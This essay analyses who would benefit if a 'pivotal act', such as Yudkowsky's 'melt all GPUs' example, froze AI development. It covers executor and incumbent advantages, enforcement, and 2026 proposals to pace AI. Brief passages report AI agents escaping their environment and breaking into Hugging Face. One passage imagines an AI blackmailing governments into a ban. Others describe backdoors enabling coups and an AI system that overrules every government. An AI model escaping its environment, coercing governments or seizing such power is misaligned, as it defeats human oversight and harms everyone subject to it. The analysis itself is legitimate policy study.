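# Who gains when a pivotal act freezes AI development

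## What a pivotal act is, and the argument about who gains

In writing on AI safety, a pivotal act is a drastic step, taken with a powerful AI, that lastingly prevents others from building an AI that would cause a catastrophe. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. It is meant to address the worry that even if careful people built a safe AI, someone less careful might soon build an unsafe one that ended the world.

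Most of the dispute over pivotal acts concerns whether one could work and whether anybody would have the right to attempt it, but there is also the question of who would gain. According to one argument, even the smallest act that only stops dangerous AI would favour the party that performs it, along with everyone who was already doing well when it happened. Such an act looks even-handed because it gives nobody any land, money or votes.

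### Why one safe AI might not be enough

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on competition between AI developers, defines an AI system as aligned with its users or designers if and only if it acts as they intend. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.) Under this definition, alignment is always with somebody, so an AI that carries out one company's wishes is aligned with that company, whatever the rest of the world thinks of those wishes.

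Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argued that one developer's success would settle very little. The chips that train AI are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing the methods, so weaker and weaker groups become able to build dangerous systems. He estimated that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. If all the powerful actors held back together, they would only postpone the deadline, unless both hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide. Building a harmless system would not solve the problem either. He gave the example of a sponge, which is safe but does nothing to stop a competitor from destroying the world six months later.

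The worry applies even if everyone solves alignment. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a future in which every AGI obeys its owner, nobody performs a pivotal act, and the number of AGIs able to improve themselves keeps growing until an owner gives a disastrous order.

*AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* (2023) lists three ways to close the gap: a pivotal act, lasting regulation, or aligned AIs that can defend everyone against unaligned ones. It expresses doubt that defence would win. A commenter beneath the post disputed that the gap exists, arguing that a well-aligned AI could use unclaimed resources in space to expand its industry so fast that any later AI would face hopeless odds, even after catching up technically. On this view, developers would need to enforce a ban only if they could not trust their own AI to grow. The objection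 is serious, but its implications for who gains are hardly more comforting, because the first mover would have a lead that nobody could close.

### The term and its history

According to the post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, an entry on the pivotal act went up in 2015 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles on alignment. The post's author began hearing the term only in 2020. It spread quickly after MIRI released a series of recorded conversations in 2021, and most people seem to have picked it up from context without reading the entry.

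Arbital's *Pivotal act* originally defined a pivotal event as anything, good or bad, that would make a large difference a billion years later. Its examples included an unaligned AI taking over the universe. This definition was awkward because people who asked for the easiest pivotal act wanted ways to save the world, and ways to destroy it are probably much easier to find. In November 2021 an editor, with Yudkowsky's agreement, rewrote the entry to match how people had come to use the term. The entry now reserves "pivotal act" for "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". It uses "existential catastrophe" for disasters and "astronomically significant event" for both.

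The entry also calls this a guarded term, meaning one that people should not stretch. They will be tempted to argue that a favourite project is pivotal because it contributes, through a long chain of events, to something that matters. Curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, do not count. A world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technology is a borderline case.

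Arbital explains the test with a deck of cards. Red aces are good superintelligences, black aces are fatal ones, and the dealing continues until an ace turns up or some other card stops the game. Slowing the deal by one per cent changes nothing important. A joker that permanently kept every ace from appearing would be hugely significant but, the entry adds, not necessarily good. Under this test, an act's significance depends on its effect on the fate of the world as a whole, not on how the players stand relative to one another when the dealing stops.

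The Arbital definition is broader than the one at the start of this section. It includes, for example, raising human intelligence far beyond its present limits, which need not stop anyone from doing anything. The question of who gains arises with acts that work by prevention. These produce a freeze, meaning any lasting stop to the advance of AI capability, however it comes about.

### "Melt all GPUs"

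Yudkowsky's standard example of a pivotal act is "melt all GPUs", or "burn all GPUs" in *AGI Ruin*. GPUs are the processors on which developers train and run most advanced AI. He offered the example as an unrealistic one, though readers have often taken it for a plan. He said that nobody should actually want to use a powerful AI this way, because aligning a system for the task would be needlessly hard. He used the example to indicate roughly how much power a pivotal act requires, calling it "a mild overestimate" of what somebody would need to stop everyone else from destroying the world within six months or three years. He also had a tactical reason for choosing an act he did not favour. Every pivotal act that he knew of was far outside what was politically acceptable, and with this one he could truthfully tell an indignant listener that he was not proposing it.

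How powerful the AI must be matters more here than the example. *AGI Ruin* claims that there are no weak pivotal acts, meaning that no act by an AI is both weak enough to be harmless in itself and strong enough to stop every other project. Other developers do not want to be stopped, and they are about as capable as anyone who would try, so only a system that can do what none of them can do could stop them.

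A pivotal act has to keep working. Melting every GPU once would not be enough, because people would make more. Defenders of the narrow definition complain that people apply the term to anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. Replying to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI allowed that a short delay can count when it comes with a second plan that needs only that much time. He added that the acts he had seen Yudkowsky describe would let people delay for as long as necessary.

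Some people in the field reject the whole idea of a pivotal act. One critic in the same discussion compared AI to a nuclear power plant, which engineers make safe through many layers of protection and rarely through one heroic intervention. In *Pivotal act intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a pivotal act as an aligned-AGI team forcibly shutting down all other AGI projects, even if without violence, and he thinks the intention itself does harm. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he instead favors change brought about by many actors and institutions. The leading companies do not seem to have embraced pivotal acts either. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* observed that the idea had gone thoroughly out of fashion with both laboratories and governments by 2023.

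### What makes an act minimal

A minimal act is a pivotal act that does nothing except stop the development of dangerous AI. *Shutting down all competing AI projects* (2024) describes such proposals as AIs that buy time and "are not supposed to reorganise the world". An act that also redistributed wealth, replaced governments or imposed a moral code would obviously create winners and losers. It is harder to show that a minimal act would, because its defenders can say it leaves everything else alone.

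The reasons for keeping the act small were largely technical. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) works backwards from a good long-run future. Humanity would need a stable period in which to think before it could choose well, and somebody would first have to end the period of acute risk. The most likely means was an AGI with only the capabilities needed for the job, because each further capability would make alignment harder. (*Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* later explained that these steps were what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well, not MIRI's own plan of action.) MIRI also had a moral reason, since it feared that anyone who rushed to fix a particular vision of the best future in place would make catastrophic mistakes. The minimal act was therefore meant to be modest about the distant future, but an act could easily be modest in this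 sense without being neutral between the parties alive when it happens, or neutral without being modest.

A negotiated treaty can pursue the same aim by other means. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a draft under which states would halt the most dangerous work and monitor the data centres capable of it, possibly for a long time. The parties consent, and none of them needs an AI that the others lack. Much of the debate in 2026 is about such coordination. In June, TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reported that the AI company Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a slowdown. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories asked the US government in July to help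 build the tools for one.

A voluntary pause binds only the developer that pauses. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced such a step in August, when the company slowed its own scaling and paused part of its training for two weeks. A voluntary pause puts the developer that pauses at a disadvantage, which is why Anthropic warned that rivals would race ahead if one company stopped alone. A pivotal act instead stops the other developers and may leave the one who acts unaffected.

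### The argument

The argument uses four terms. The executor is the company, state or group that performs the act. A rival is any other developer, or a state backing one, whose AI work the act stops. An incumbent is anyone who holds an advantage in wealth, arms, markets or AI on the day the freeze begins. The baseline is the outcome we compare a freeze with when we say that somebody gains or loses by it.

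1. To perform the act, the executor needs a capability that others lack, and the act need not remove that capability.
2. The act takes from rivals the means of catching up.
3. Stopping AI closes a route by which weaker parties could have improved their position.
4. The stop lasts long enough to matter.

Therefore even a minimal act favours its executor and present incumbents.

The first half of premise 1 is about as secure as anything in this subject, because the people who devised the pivotal act insist on it. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* lists a technological edge among the conditions of success, and Yudkowsky's claim that no weak act exists amounts to much the same thing. The edge would also be large. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a paper on the dangers of aligned AI, argues that human control of an AGI able to dominate humanity would concentrate power more than anything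 before it. The second half of the premise is only that the act *need not* remove the executor's capability, so an act could still disable the executor's system along with all the others. What an executor would retain depends on the details.

Premise 2 follows almost directly from the definition, since an act that left rivals free to build equally powerful systems would have failed. It does not follow strictly, because the act has to block only dangerous AI. If a good deal of useful AI capability is safe, rivals might keep gaining ground there.

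Premise 3 is the least certain because it depends on what continued AI development would have done for poorer countries, smaller firms and ordinary workers, which nobody can observe. *Against racing to AGI* grants that an aligned AGI put to good use could greatly increase human welfare, but that benefit may still be badly divided. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that predicts AI will resemble earlier technologies, lists inequality among the likely harms. If AI would mainly have enriched those already ahead, stopping it would deprive few weaker parties of gains they would otherwise have made.

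On premise 4, a pivotal act must last by definition, but its advocates do not want it to last forever. Arbital says that in the nice case an AI would prevent hostile superintelligences "only temporarily", and MIRI's stable period is supposed to end once people know enough to proceed. How long is long enough also depends on what one measures. Five years without progress could ruin a rival company but barely change the distribution of wealth between nations.

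Whether the act "favours" someone depends on the baseline. If the alternative is a race that ends in human extinction, everyone who survives gains from the act, including rivals. A proponent of the argument can accept this and still hold that the gains are very unequal.

### Two claims in one conclusion

The conclusion combines two claims that people often conflate. The executor claim is that the party performing the act gains over its rivals, and it depends on premises 1, 2 and 4. The incumbent claim is that, in any field, a freeze favours whoever is already ahead over whoever is behind. It depends on premises 3 and 4 and does not require an executor.

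The executor claim and the incumbent claim can each be true while the other is false. MIRI thought that AGI might come from anything between a small Silicon Valley startup and a large multinational collaboration. If the startup gets there first and imposes a one-sided freeze, which takes AI from rivals while the executor keeps its own, the executor claim holds. The incumbent claim may well fail, because a firm that was unknown a year earlier now has a power that the richest companies and best-armed states cannot match. If the freeze is instead a general halt, which stops every developer at its present level, including the executor, the executor claim fails because nobody gains from being the one who acted. But the incumbent claim holds if AI would have helped the weak to catch up, because the countries with the most money and weapons keep their lead.

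The same party can also both gain and lose. A rich state with the second-best AI programme loses as a rival to the executor, but gains as an incumbent because it is now safer from everyone below it.

Two complaints about Anthropic from June 2026 show the difference. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* (2026) noted that the company was calling for a slowdown in a race in which it remained a front-runner. That is a suspicion about incumbents, since a worldwide slowdown could benefit Anthropic even though it would bind the company too. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, objected that the imbalance of power grows when a leading laboratory uses its best model for frontier research while denying others that use. Howard's complaint is much closer to the executor claim. A slowdown that bound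 every laboratory equally would answer his complaint but not the suspicion about incumbents.

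## What the executor keeps and what its rivals lose

The executor claim depends on what the executor still has after the act. Premise 1 allows for an executor that gives up its advantage immediately. Whether that would be viable depends mostly on how the freeze is maintained afterwards.

### The day after

Suppose a company uses its AI to destroy every large GPU cluster except its own. It still has a running system that can do things no other system can. Before the attack, customers and governments could expect a competitor to offer something similar before long. Now they have no alternative, and the company can charge what it likes or refuse to serve people it distrusts.

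The company also has the system's weights, the numbers that training produces and the finished model consists of. They are easy to copy but need hardware to run, and they matter most if the company melted its own chips along with everybody else's. Running one copy of a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so a company that still had the weights could recover its position with a modest number of chips. A rival that had not finished its model would need a whole new cluster to train it.

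Working GPUs are also valuable because they do plenty of harmless work. If an act destroyed them all, rivals would lose the chips behind their translation services and medical research as well as the ones they were using to build something dangerous. Ordinary processors could take over part of this work, but for many purposes the executor would have the only good AI left. Melting GPUs is therefore a poor example of a minimal act. *We should think about the pivotal act again* mentions a later version of Yudkowsky's example that comes closer, in which somebody subtly alters all GPUs so that no AI can train on them. Rivals could then presumably keep running their existing models and would lose only the ability to build better ones.

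Of the executor's advantages, know-how is the least exclusive. Engineers would still know how to design chips after the existing ones were melted, and rival researchers would still know most of what they knew about training models. Unlike them, the executor would also know how to build a system that works and that it could trust with the act. This knowledge would be worth most if the freeze ended and everyone started again.

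Finally, the executor may be able to repeat the act. Even if it never does, any government thinking of building a new chip factory has to consider the risk of losing it. The executor may also control when the freeze ends. A comment on *Pivotal acts might not be what you think they are* points out that somebody must be able to stop the enforcing system once people know how to build aligned AI, or humanity would forgo most of the value of its future. Whoever can stop it decides when development resumes, and could probably decide who resumes first.

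### A lead that stops shrinking

Most of these things are worth more after the act than before it, even though the executor has acquired nothing new. If a developer is six months ahead in a race and its rivals keep pace, any ability it gains first stays exclusive to it for six months. After a one-sided freeze of twenty years, the same ability stays exclusive for twenty years. Rivals also lose bargaining power, because a developer in second place can bargain with the leader only while both expect it to be able to do soon what the leader does now.

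Some experts expect leads to grow rather than shrink. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this school of thought the dominance doctrine in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, their survey of expert expectations. The doctrine holds that the first actor to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human minds, will gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate everyone else militarily and economically. Once AI systems do most AI research, its pace depends on how good those systems are, so the leader moves fastest and the gap widens. The leader's AI also designs weapons, perhaps including cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation. The leader could then stop all other AI programmes by threats or war, which Amadori and colleagues say would "permanently cement a position of dominance".

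This claim describes what would follow if the dominance doctrine were correct. The doctrine assumes that people can keep a superintelligence under control, which many of the experts in the same survey deny. It is also hard to use the claim as evidence that the act itself benefits the executor. If the gap would have widened anyway, the executor would have dominated without a freeze, and stopping the others mainly protects it against surprises. If leads normally shrink, the act makes much more difference to the executor's position. The executor comes out ahead in both cases, but the freeze causes most of its rivals' losses only if leads normally shrink.

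### Why enforcement favours keeping the system

An executor who destroys AI chips still faces the people who would replace them. *We should think about the pivotal act again* criticizes the idea of burning GPUs for focusing too much on hardware and too little on people and power structures. A commenter on *Pivotal act intentions* expected every government on Earth to treat the team behind such an act as an enemy. Unless the team could defend itself militarily, the commenter thought, governments would destroy it, rebuild the factories and carry on as before in a more hostile world.

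The system has to melt new GPUs as they appear and withstand the world's attempts to stop it. A commenter on *Pivotal acts might not be what you think they are* saw two ways this could happen: governments have accepted the plan, or the system is very hard to stop.

An executor acting without the consent of governments therefore has to find new clusters, destroy them and survive retaliation for as long as the freeze lasts. It cannot do any of this after giving up its advantage, because the parties it must restrain include the best-armed states. Premise 1, that the act need not remove the executor's capability, is too weak for such an executor, which must keep that capability to maintain the freeze.

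Enforcement would also get harder over time. Chip designers could study how the system detects AI processors and disguise them as something else, or researchers could learn to train models on ordinary processors. Somebody would have to keep improving the enforcement, probably with the help of an AI at least as inventive as the people trying to evade it. This is a reason to keep a general system rather than just a fixed device that melts one kind of chip.

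In a 2024 online debate among people who work on AI safety, several participants argued about what to call the result of a pivotal act. One thought the executor would not have to replace any government. It would block all AI projects, keep military supremacy so it could continue blocking them, and use both coercion and trade to get governments to help or at least stay out of the way. The participant called this a "feudal arrangement with a minimalist central power".

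Another participant denied that this was taking over the world, since governments could remain exactly as they were, alongside an invincible system that melted any GPU farm above a certain size. On this view, people who hear of a plan to take over the world imagine someone replacing governments and writing all the laws, which is very different from forcing a single policy on everyone. The participant also distinguished between having the power to take over the world and actually doing so, but accepted a third person's description of the plan as "pretty world-takeover-adjacent".

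The two sides disagreed much more about the label than about the facts. In both descriptions, one party can overrule every government on one subject and no government can overrule it. States keep their territory, taxes and laws, but they can no longer refuse the executor, and only its restraint limits its power to AI. The distinction between having power and using it is fair when judging how the executor behaves, but it helps a rival much less, because a rival has to plan around what the executor could do.

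### If the executor keeps everything

The executor gains most when it keeps its general AI and the hardware to run it. Every other party then falls permanently behind it economically and militarily.

Sharing the benefits of AGI could reduce rivals' economic losses. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a hopeful scenario in which the first people to control a superhuman AGI declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with as little force as possible, and agree to share the AGI's benefits broadly so that other governments sign up, at least on paper. They then use the AGI to work out how to build a sovereign AI, one that acts on good values instead of taking orders, before somebody malicious gets control. Almost everyone might end up richer than they would in a race. But they would depend on the AGI's controllers, who could stop sharing, and that small group would have far more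 influence than anyone else over what came after the freeze.

It is also unclear who within the executor would benefit. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups" in a state that wins the AI race. Whoever controlled the superintelligence could subvert any political or military authority, and an engineer might gain that control by inserting a hidden backdoor. A group that openly controlled the superintelligence would be powerful enough to ignore checks and balances.

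*Shutting down all competing AI projects* describes a less violent case. A limited AI has removed every outside threat, and the people in charge of it vote on whether to launch a more powerful one. These people have artificially enhanced abilities, and the most recently enhanced discover that the procedure has changed their values. The others could take away their votes if they found out, so this group pushes for an early launch of a design that nobody has properly examined. In a second case, the general public controls the limited AI, and a launch requires two thirds of the vote in a referendum. A majority that has the two thirds now but loses supporters every year has a reason to launch while it still can. Both cases are hypothetical, and the first depends on many assumptions. But they make it plausible that competition would continue inside the executor after it had ended outside, and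 that one faction would collect most of the gain.

### If it keeps only an enforcement tool

An executor could retire its general system and keep only what it needs to police the ban. *Narrow AI Nanny*, a paper on preventing superintelligence, considers using narrow AI, which handles a limited range of tasks, because a superintelligent guardian would raise the same control problems as the superintelligence it was meant to prevent. Somebody would first use narrow AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, then use the system to control the world closely enough that nobody could create a superintelligence. The paper describes the result as a global surveillance state, or "AI Police".

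A narrow AI can still give the people who run it broad power. Anyone who can watch the whole world for hidden data centres can also see troop movements and commercial secrets. Physical enforcement has the same problem. If tiny machines could cross the open surface of the Earth, find every GPU farm and melt it without hurting anyone, making them melt other things, or credibly threatening to, would probably not be much harder. People who discuss the melting example have suggested that the team could use this ability to defend itself, but it would be just as useful for getting its way on matters unrelated to AI.

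However, some defenders of pivotal acts expect the first aligned systems to be only barely safe, and only for a few simple tasks. They would prefer a system that does physical engineering and has almost no understanding of human beings. An executor could not safely ask such a system to run an economy or outmanoeuvre diplomats, so its gain might be quite limited. This argument is weaker for tasks that resemble the original one, since a system that can safely melt GPUs might also be able to melt tanks.

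How much the executor gains depends largely on who can change the tool's instructions. If the executor can exempt its own laboratories, it can keep advancing AI while everyone else cannot. If the tool melts the executor's chips too and nobody can redirect it, the executor gains almost nothing. But then nobody could switch the tool off either, even after people had learned to build AI safely, so its designers would have a strong reason to include a switch. That switch would be very valuable to whoever held it, though the designers could divide control of it among several governments.

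### If the system shuts itself down

An executor that melts every GPU once and then switches off keeps little, but the freeze does not last. A commenter on *Pivotal acts might not be what you think they are* imagined a way around this. An AI decides that it is too dangerous to keep running, but before it halts, it persuades, tricks and blackmails the governments of all major powers into banning further AI research, and leaves them proof that it could have done far worse.

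The post's author found this idea interesting and suggested a gentler version, in which a powerful AI gives people rigorous evidence of how hard alignment is, and they choose to stop developing AI. But if an AI obtained a ban and then shut down, the ban might lapse because the AI would no longer be there to make governments keep it.

If the ban did hold, the executor would keep little besides its know-how. If it also kept a copy of the weights, the shutdown would be only a promise. The states that enforced the ban would gain instead. This is clearer in the same commenter's other scenario, in which a misaligned AI tries to seize power and narrowly fails, killing between tens of thousands and millions of people. The major powers then ban AI development and use military force to discourage any government from breaking the ban. Nobody planned a pivotal act, but the states with the strongest armies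 now decide what everyone else may build. The post's author thought that outcome probably had less than a 10 per cent chance. Governments that had watched an AI nearly take over would probably try to build their own, perhaps because they did not understand the danger, or because they thought others were rushing and that they could do it better.

*Pivotal acts might not be what you think they are* identifies only one pivotal act that would not put a single entity in control. The act is to write an article about alignment that is so clear, and spreads so well, that nobody who reads it could build a misaligned AI by accident. Control would then be spread across the minds of its readers, so no executor would gain from the act and rivals would lose nothing they ought to want. Nobody knows how to write such an article, and in its simplest form the plan relies on nobody wanting to build a misaligned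 AI on purpose.

### If a government takes the system

An executor may not get to decide what it keeps. A company's staff and data centres are inside some state's territory, and critics of pivotal acts expect the nearest authority to arrest the team, confiscate the AI and put it to other uses. The backing of a small state such as Singapore might not be enough. Larger governments would badly want the system, and they would have a grievance because the small state had helped destroy a great deal of other people's property. One answer is that threatening a country is much less attractive when its ally can find and melt arbitrary objects. Another is that the team could move itself and its AI out of reach before acting, perhaps even to the Moon.

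Defenders can also argue that a pivotal act, by definition, must survive the reaction to it, so if a government bombs the servers or arrests the researchers, the attempt has failed and the world is back where it started. This argument works for bombing, because nobody would be left to enforce the freeze, but not if a government seizes the system intact and keeps using it against foreign developers, as it would have every reason to do. The freeze would then survive, and the world would be as safe from rival AIs as the planners had hoped, but the government would be the one to benefit.

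If a state seized the system, the company that built it would lose nearly everything. The gain would go to a state that was already powerful, because a weak one could neither take the system from its makers nor keep it from other states. The executor claim and the incumbent claim can imply different winners when a startup acts alone, but after a seizure they imply the same one.

A state could reach the same position without seizing anything. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* describes a pivotal act by a state as an extreme and illegal form of AI regulation. It adds that states might use aligned AIs to help enforce hardware rules, which would have a similar effect and probably be legal. Other countries would find the legal version easier to accept, though the enforcing state might still have an AI they lacked.

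### A blueprint for somebody else

MIRI's defenders in the 2024 debate denied that the planners were seeking an advantage. One compared the work to designing a government agency rather than taking charge of one. The institution would have power only under certain conditions, and MIRI's people would not wield it. Another participant gave the example of a blacksmith who makes a sword for a customer planning to overthrow the king. The blacksmith expects only the ordinary price and is helping someone else seek power.

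By one participant's account, MIRI had planned until about 2016 to build a powerful AI itself, and some sceptics suspected that it would still have used one if it had built one first. The later conduct of MIRI's leaders supports the defenders, because the international ban they now advocate would leave MIRI without such an AI too. *Aligned to whom?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, argues that people can agree on a ban without settling whose values an AI should follow.

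Even if the defenders are right about everybody's motives, a pivotal act still gives power to whoever carries it out. The person who began the debate argued that outsiders reasonably judge a plan by its effect on the balance of power, because good intentions are hard to prove and people often invent noble reasons for seeking power. Intentions matter even less to the question of who gains, since a rival that cannot develop AI for twenty years loses those years whether the executor was ambitious or reluctant.

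The blueprint defence is more persuasive as a point about design. If an institution could use its AI only against dangerous projects, the people running it would have a weaker position and so a smaller advantage. But the limits would have to bind an organisation that no outsider could overpower. Even if its founders wrote the limits into a charter, they would need a way to stop their successors from ignoring it.

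### When the gain is a choice

The executor's gain is unavoidable if other parties can rebuild, want to, and nobody else is willing to stop them, because the executor must then stay stronger than all of them for as long as the freeze lasts. Advocates of pivotal acts usually have this situation in mind. They turn to such acts because they expect governments not to cooperate.

A freeze that governments can enforce does not require anyone to keep a superior AI. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes that governments prevent AGI by capping the computing power that anyone may use to train or run an AI. They would write the caps into law and have manufacturers build them into the chips. Aguirre considers this practical because only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware, so governments can check compliance through the existing supply chain. In the longer term, the scheme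 requires international agreements, as controlling nuclear weapons does.

Aguirre's scheme is not a pivotal act, and it might well favour the countries where the chip companies are based. But if an act somehow led governments to adopt rules like these, the executor could hand over enforcement and delete its system, so keeping the system would be its own choice.

An executor that has to police the freeze itself still has considerable choice about which advantages it keeps. It needs better surveillance and more force than everyone else, so it cannot avoid the advantage these give it. But it does not need to sell AI services to the countries it has disarmed, or to let its own laboratories continue work that it forbids elsewhere. It might eventually allow that work, however, if people became so good at evading the ban that it needed a better AI to catch them.

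## How the form of a freeze decides who gains

Premise 2 of the argument is that the act deprives rivals of the means to catch up. Whether it does depends on the form of the freeze. Two freezes that look identical on the day they begin can leave rivals in very different positions a few years later.

### Three freezes compared

Suppose three developers have AI systems that score 100, 90 and 60 on some scale of capability that everyone accepts.

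Suppose three developers have AI systems with capability scores of 100, 90 and 60. A ceiling caps the most capable systems but lets those behind catch up to the cap. If the cap is 100, the leader has to stop at once, while the other two can continue until they also reach 100. A general halt binds everyone, including the party that carries out the freeze (the executor), so the scores stay at 100, 90 and 60. In a one-sided freeze, only the executor keeps its AI, so if the leader is the executor, the scores become 100, 0 and 0.

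| Form of freeze | Leader | Second developer | Third developer | Leader's margin over the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling at 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| General halt | 100 | 90 | 60 | 10 |
| One-sided freeze | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The leader ends up with 100 every time, so the difference to its position comes entirely from what happens to the other two.

The zeros apply to an act that destroys the rivals' systems or the chips they run on. If the rivals can still run their old models but cannot train new ones, a one-sided freeze starts at 100, 90 and 60, as a general halt does. The executor can then rise to 150 or 200. An outsider could tell a one-sided freeze from a general halt only by finding out whether the executor was still training new models.

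### What rivals would have done without the freeze

Whether a rival loses from any of these freezes depends on how it would have done without one. Suppose all three developers would have gained 20 points a year. After two years they would stand at 140, 130 and 100, as far apart as when they began. With a ceiling at 100, the second developer reaches it after six months and the third after two years. At that point the third developer is no worse off than it would have been without the ceiling, while the leader is 40 points lower.

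After five years the ceiling looks less favorable to the third developer. It would have reached 160 if the race had continued, but the ceiling still holds it at 100, so it has given up 60 points of capability in return for equality with the leader. A hospital that uses the developer's model for medical research would prefer the 60 points, while an army or a company competing for customers might prefer the equality.

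A general halt keeps the leader 10 and 40 points ahead of its rivals. It prevents them from catching up, but in this race the gaps would have stayed the same without a halt.

The weaker developers might even have been falling further behind, as the dominance doctrine predicts. Suppose each system's score grows by 20 per cent a year. After two years the scores are 144, about 130 and about 86, and the leader's margin over the third developer has grown from 40 points to about 58. A general halt would have kept the margin at 40, leaving the weakest developer closer to the leader than if the race had continued.

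Premise 2 is most convincing when the rivals are improving faster than the leader. If the second developer gains 30 points a year and the leader gains 20, they draw level at 120 after one year, and a year later the second developer is ahead by 150 to 140. A general halt prevents the second developer from catching up. A ceiling lets it draw level but not pull ahead, which is still a loss for a company that would otherwise have taken the lead.

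AI companies often overtake each other. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) described how OpenAI looked unstoppable until the autumn of 2025, when Google's Gemini models began to outperform its own. By the spring, Anthropic was leading. A general halt could therefore have left a different company ahead depending on whether it came in autumn, winter or spring. The executor of a pivotal act does not need lucky timing, because it can act only while it has something the others lack.

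### What the freeze treats as dangerous

A minimal act is allowed to stop only dangerous AI, which seems to favour a ceiling. If a system at 100 is already running safely, keeping the third developer from going from 60 to 90 makes nobody safer. A general halt would then be more than minimal because it forbids harmless work, and a one-sided freeze that destroys the rivals' systems would go further still.

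However, this assumes that danger depends only on capability. A careful developer might build a safe system at 100 while a careless one builds a lethal system at 70. Anyone who believed a rival was that careless would want to keep the rival below 70 and leave the careful developer alone, and could honestly call the resulting one-sided freeze minimal. But the executor would probably decide who was careful, and its rivals would have good reason to distrust that decision even if it was right.

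The level of the cap also affects who gains. If systems become dangerous at 80, the cap has to be below 80, and the two leading developers must give up capability they already have. At a cap of 79, all three developers end up at 79, and the leader loses 21 points and its whole margin. If the cap is 120 and every developer gains 20 points a year, the leader reaches the cap after one year, the second developer after a year and a half, and the third after three years. The leader therefore keeps some of its margin for two years after reaching the cap. Developers who agree that a cap is needed may still disagree about the number, and the leader has a reason to want a high one.

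### The proposals of 2026

The 2026 dispute over slowing AI is a useful test because people at the leading companies were asking for the slowdown. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), earlier calls for a slowdown had come from AI sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres.

In July, the laboratory employees published a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Allwork.Space's *More than 1100 tech workers urge U.S. to back global effort* (2026). A few days later, Willison put the number of signers at 1,324. The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told reporters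 that his company had helped shape the wording and that pacing was in everyone's interest.

The petition's central request concerns tools but doesn't specify whom they would restrict. Because the same tools could enforce either a ceiling or a general halt, the request alone is not enough to check Altman's claim about everyone's interest. A startup two years behind the leaders would have good reason to support a ceiling but little to support a halt.

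According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki wrote in a blog post that he believed no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. By then, OpenAI's own agents had escaped their intended environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The most detailed plan came in September from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, as it increasingly helped to build its successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned swarm of agents could do. He thought an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

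His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately and asked governments to require it of the other leading companies.
2. Leading companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.
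3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that those governments comply.

Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Capability keeps rising under his plan, so the plan is closer to a speed limit than a strict freeze. The question of who gains still arises, in a slightly different form.

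On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed another kind of limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, this time on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that they wanted the laboratories to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, added that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. OpenAI did not give a number for the lowest threshold, set a timetable or say who would enforce the limits.

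The US government preferred to let AI development continue. At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Such an accord changes the balance between companies very little, because challengers can still overtake the leader and the leader can still pull away.

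### Whom a speed limit binds

A speed limit can apply to each developer separately or only to the most capable systems in the world. Suppose it halves the pace from 20 points a year to 10. If every developer has to obey it, the scores after two years are 120, 110 and 80. The leader is still ahead by 10 and 40 points, but its lead in time has doubled. The second developer now reaches each new level a year after the leader instead of six months, and the third reaches it four years after instead of two. A company that sells access to the best model gains considerably from this, because it can offer each new ability for twice as long before anyone else does.

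If the limit applies only to the frontier, meaning the highest level anyone has reached, it works like a ceiling that rises by 10 points a year. The other two developers can still gain 20 points a year until they reach it. The second draws level after one year, when both are at 110, and the third after four years, when all are at 140. The result for the challengers is the opposite of before, although the slogan and the leader's slower pace are the same.

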